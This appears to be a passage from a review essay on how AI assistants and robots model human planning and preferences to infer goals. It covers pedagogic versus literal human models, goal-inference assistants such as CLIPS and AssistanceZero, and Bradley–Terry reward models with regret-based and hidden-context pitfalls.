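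Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff U. Let H₀ be the literal person and H₁ the pedagogic one, and let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that respond best to each of them. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best partner for the person it expects. The middle one holds if teaching a literal robot works at least as well as not teaching it. In that case, wrongly assuming that someone is teaching is never better than wrongly assuming that they aren't, and it can be much worse. The ranking puts the sophisticated robot first when its assumption is right, so it doesn't support using simple models in general.

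In practice, the literal robot did even better than the theorem requires. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from an experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points. One group earned points only for themselves. The other knew that a learner would watch them, and earned extra when the learner did well. The pedagogic model came from psychological research on these same demonstrations, yet the literal robot identified the safe colours slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot, even from the people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant.

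Part of the explanation is that people vary. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to make the pedagogic robot less accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified. A mixed model predicted the demonstrations far better, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's inferences.

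Better prediction can even make inference worse. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small numerical example, which could describe a cook who makes salad three times and soup six times. The cook starts the salads by reaching for lettuce twice and a tomato once, and the soups by reaching for a tomato twice and the pot four times. An accurate model matches these frequencies exactly, while an inaccurate one predicts that the cook starts soup with a tomato two thirds of the time instead of one third.

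Under both models, lettuce means salad and the pot means soup, so the models differ only on the three tomatoes. Suppose the observer considers salad and soup equally likely beforehand. After a tomato, the accurate model leaves the odds even, so it gives the three true meals a combined probability of 1/8. The inaccurate model gives soup a probability of 2/3. Two of the three tomatoes went into soup, so its combined probability is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.15. The inaccurate model does better because its error cancels the observer's mistaken belief that the cook makes salad as often as soup. With the right starting odds, the accurate model would do equally well. A developer who improves the model of how people act but leaves a wrong assumption about what they usually want may get worse inferences.

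### Assistants that infer goals

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of robot that offer help unprompted. One kind infers the user's goal and plans towards it, but it usually needs a list of possible goals and a ready-made model of how people pursue them. The other kind predicts the user's next action and performs it. It needs neither the list nor the model, but it ignores the reason for the action. *MindZero* (2026) describes a risk of inferring goals, using the example of a helper that watches someone assemble coloured blocks. If the helper waits too long, it can't save the person much work, but if it commits too early, it may work towards the wrong goal and have to change course.

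Words can settle a guess sooner. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, extended Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the method for people who plan a little at a time, to people who also give instructions. Their assistant, CLIPS, assumes that the person makes a joint plan for both of them, using a limited search and noisily rational choices, and sometimes puts part of the plan into words. A language model estimates how likely those words would be under each plan. The assistant then calculates

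P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan).

The assistant infers the person's goal only from the person's actions. If it also treated its own standing still as part of the person's plan, it would conclude that the person had chosen a goal they needed no help with.

CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible. In one maze with two red doors, a player asks it to unlock a red door, and it opens the one that leads to both of the gems the player might want. In a simulated home, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that they need three of each.

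The table gives the results for 30 maze problems. The last column is the proportion of the suggested help that was right.

| Who or what inferred the goal | Probability given to the true goal | Right help |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% |
| The same method, words only | 0.55 | 90% |
| The same method, actions only | 0.31 | 43% |
| GPT-4V, a 2023 language model | 0.29 | 39% |
| Human volunteers | 0.67 | 83% |

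Combining words with actions clearly helped. The test is weaker evidence for the value of modelling limited planning, because no version of the assistant assumed an unlimited planner. The player was also a simulation that followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes, and the 100 human volunteers only judged the player's goal and how to help.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant with real players on a much larger problem. The player builds a house in Minecraft, and the assistant helps without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the player has in mind. The researchers treat this as an assistance game, in which the player and the assistant share a reward function that only the player knows. A neural network predicts the player's actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan.

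With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player removed a block from a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant lowered the rest of the wall to match.

The most effective human models for training this assistant combined imitation of people with look-ahead search, which the purely imitative models in the cooking game lacked. This modestly supports including some planning in the model of the person, although nobody designed the search to match how people think.

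*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) tests a robot that helps a cook whose intended meal may not be on any predefined list. A language model proposes meals that fit what the cook has said and done. The robot asks a question when its uncertainty, measured by the entropy −Σ p log p over the possible meals, exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. In 967 simulated sessions, a robot that never asked was right about the meal at 57.5% of the steps and caused 4.9 unnecessary steps per meal. When the robot could ask, it asked about two questions per session, its accuracy rose to 75%, and the unnecessary steps fell to 4.1. Better inference from behaviour had not produced these gains. However, the simulated cooks never made mistakes and always knew what they wanted,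 and the researchers ran only three trials with real people.

The most direct test with people is *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 people used a joystick to make a robot arm do household tasks. A language model proposes possible goals, and the system raises the probability of a goal when the person pushes the joystick in a direction that serves it. This is a very simple model of a person. The system starts helping only when one goal has a probability above 0.8, and even then it contributes a tenth of the movement. If the person's pushes match none of the goals, it returns full control to them.

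Eleven of the 12 participants preferred this system to the alternatives. Participants spent less time steering than under direct control, although they succeeded about as often and took about as long overall. One alternative took over whenever it had settled on a goal, and participants complained that it kept interrupting them with wrong guesses. Another did worse even though participants told it their goal aloud, and they complained that it resisted their movements, so knowing the goal was evidently not enough. A crude model of the person did little harm when the person could overrule it at any moment, but a user who is asleep while an assistant books flights cannot do that.

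None of these user studies compares two assistants that differ only in how they model people's planning. A near-rational model already works well when people walk straight to their goal, so a fair comparison would need tasks in which people make serious mistakes, such as the mazes where someone wastes a key.

### Reward models for chat assistants

A chat assistant learns from people through a reward model, the reward function that developers fit to annotators' comparisons of answers. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is noisy rationality applied to a pair. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, and β = 1, then

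P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training adjusts the rewards until the recorded comparisons are as probable as possible. If annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, the fitted difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The probabilities depend only on this difference, so the comparisons cannot show whether both answers are good or both are bad. They also cannot separate β from the rewards, as with the airport driver.

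The formula also does not specify what an annotator is scoring, which matters when the items being compared are long. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) study people who compare short clips of a vehicle driving across a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Most methods assume that people compare the total reward within each clip, but people may instead compare regret, which is how far the driving falls short of the best possible decisions.

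Suppose the destination is ten moves away, so the best route is worth 50 − 10 = 40 points. In one clip the vehicle drives three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin. In the other it drives three moves towards the destination and picks up nothing.

| | Total reward in the clip | Best possible total from the start | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away, with a coin | −2 | −2 + 37 = 35 | 5 |
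| Towards the destination | −3 | −3 + 43 = 40 | 0 |

Someone who compares total reward will choose the coin clip 73% of the time, while someone who compares regret will choose it less than 1% of the time. The clips contain the same number of moves and differ only in the coin. If annotators compare regret but the developer assumes they compare total reward, the fitted model can therefore match their choices only by giving the coin a reward of about −5, and an AI trained on that model would avoid coins.

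Both assumptions describe, at the computational level, the question annotators are answering. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that regret fits people's comparisons better and leads to better reward functions. The two assumptions mostly agree for single answers from a chat assistant, but they differ when annotators judge a long series of decisions, such as those of a language model carrying out a task in many steps.

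### Hidden context

A reward model can also go wrong because of hidden context, meaning a fact that affected the annotator's choice but that the model lacks. Suppose someone strongly prefers short answers when busy and long ones when not, and is busy half the time. If nobody records which comparisons they made while busy, the two preferences cancel out, and the reward model treats the person as indifferent to length. Lowering β would make the model's predictions less confident, but the model still couldn't predict when the person wants a short answer.

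When annotators differ, a single Bradley–Terry model can rank one answer first even though most of them prefer another. Consider three answers to a programming question: bare code, code with comments, and a long tutorial. In this example, 55% of the annotators are experts, who like bare code best, then commented code, then the tutorial. The other 45% are beginners, who like commented code best, then the tutorial, then bare code. If each pair comes up equally often and annotators always choose the answer they prefer, bare code wins 55% of its comparisons. Commented code wins 45% of its comparisons with bare code and all of those with the tutorial, an average of 72.5%. The model ranks answers by their wins, so it puts commented code first, although most annotators prefer bare code.

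Commented code may be a sensible compromise, but nobody decided on it. If the tutorial were not an option, bare code would come first. A model could avoid the need for a compromise by asking whether the user is an expert.

The annotator's purpose may be hidden too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their judgements when they believed a system would learn from them, and sometimes overrode their own views to instil norms they thought it should have. These annotators resemble Milli and Dragan's pedagogic people, and a reward model that takes their judgements literally may treat what they meant to teach as what they themselves prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research that found that instructions to prefer helpful or harmless answers leave annotators a lot of room for interpretation, and that annotators interpret them differently.

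### Fitting people to the model

Developers usually respond to such mismatches by improving the model of the annotator. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people compare clips, so that their choices would match the model. In one experiment, they displayed each clip's total reward or regret next to it. This isn't practical outside a laboratory, because it requires already knowing the reward function. In others, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, or only changed the question. They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for total reward) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret), rather than which path people preferred.

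The table compares each method with a control group. The last column is based on how often the learned rewards led to near-perfect driving.

| Method | Target | Comparisons moved towards the target | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Total reward | Yes | Better |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training in the same game | Total reward | Yes | Worse |
| Training in the same game | Regret | Yes | Better |
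| Training, then a new game | Total reward | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No | Better |
| Changing the question | Total reward | Slightly | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | Not significantly | Better |

The experiment that showed people the numbers had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. In the experiment with the "worse" result, the training did get people to compare total reward, as the model assumed, but the learned rewards were poorer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability problems with comparisons of total reward. An accurate model of the annotator is little use if the annotator's answers lack the information the developer needs.

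The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping they would consider both the points in the clip and where the vehicle ended up. The question did not significantly shift people that way, but it did significantly shift them towards regret.

Fitting people to the model has practical advantages. No model matches people exactly, and a developer may want a simple one because it needs less data or computation. Changing a question takes almost no effort. Milli and Dragan similarly propose building robots that people find easier to teach, instead of robots with ever more elaborate assumptions about their teachers.

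The approach also has limits. Participants in the driving game pursued points the experimenters had assigned, so the results show that people can report a known goal in a particular way, but not that the method leaves their own wants intact. An annotator judging the "immediate outcomes" of medical advice might ignore later effects they care about. Learning to calculate regret and then a second game also seems to have tired participants. And the method needs annotators who can be instructed, so it doesn't help an assistant that learns by watching its user at home and has to fit its model to that person.

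Developers who can instruct their annotators may be able to ask them to compare both total reward and regret. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, comparing total reward shows that winning is better than losing, and comparing regret shows that buying the ticket was a poor decision. An AI trained only on the total-reward comparison might buy tickets, while one trained only on the regret comparison might not learn what to do with a winning ticket.

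### Assistants that reason like their users

The work discussed so far uses a model of how people think to find out what they want. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that in high-stakes decisions many people also want an AI to reason as they would if they had enough time and information, and to explain that reasoning truthfully. If so, an assistant that inferred the right goal but pursued it in an unfamiliar way might still fail its user.

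Their evidence includes a survey of 150 people in the United States about three imaginary systems, all equally accurate. One could not explain its decisions, one could explain its reasoning but the reasoning might feel foreign, and one reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. About 87% of participants could imagine situations in which they would prefer the humanlike system. Clear majorities preferred it in five of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting, but few cared how an AI predicts the weather.

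These descriptions may have biased the answers, since few people would choose "foreign" over "thoughtful" when nothing else differs. They also refer to a sensible person in general, not to the participant. A more specific question concerned self-driving cars and the allocation of donated kidneys. More than a quarter of participants called it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter called it very desirable. Participants did not have to give up any accuracy for this or use a real system. In studies of actual decisions that Keswani and colleagues cite, dermatologists trusted an AI more when its explanations overlapped with their own. This is consistent with the participants' answers, but it is only a correlation.

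An assistant of this kind needs to do more than match its user's choices. In earlier interviews, many people described decision rules with thresholds, whereas alignment methods often assume that people add up weighted factors. Suppose a doctor rules out any patient whose chance of surviving a kidney transplant is below 60%, then chooses whoever has waited longest. A weighted sum of survival and waiting time might agree with nearly all of the doctor's past decisions. But it could give a kidney to a patient with a 50% chance who had waited exceptionally long, and the doctor would not recognise the reasoning as theirs.

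Keswani and colleagues ask which level of description such an assistant should match for users to feel that it reasons as they do, since "how I think" could refer to anything from neural activity to moral principles. This question is narrower than which level is right for explaining the mind, which cognitive scientists haven't agreed on. Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with the reasons people are aware of, such as which facts they consider and how they combine them. The answer may differ between users. For example, a radiologist might care about details of an image, and a general physician about test results and the patient's circumstances.

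A model can match people's conscious reasons without capturing how they actually decide. A hiring manager may sincerely say they value a range of educational backgrounds, but strongly favour graduates of elite universities when choosing. A process model fitted to those choices would reproduce the favouritism. An assistant that followed the manager's stated reasons would recommend different candidates, possibly ones the manager would reject. Keswani and colleagues propose that the assistant show the manager the conflict and ask whether to change the model or the decision.
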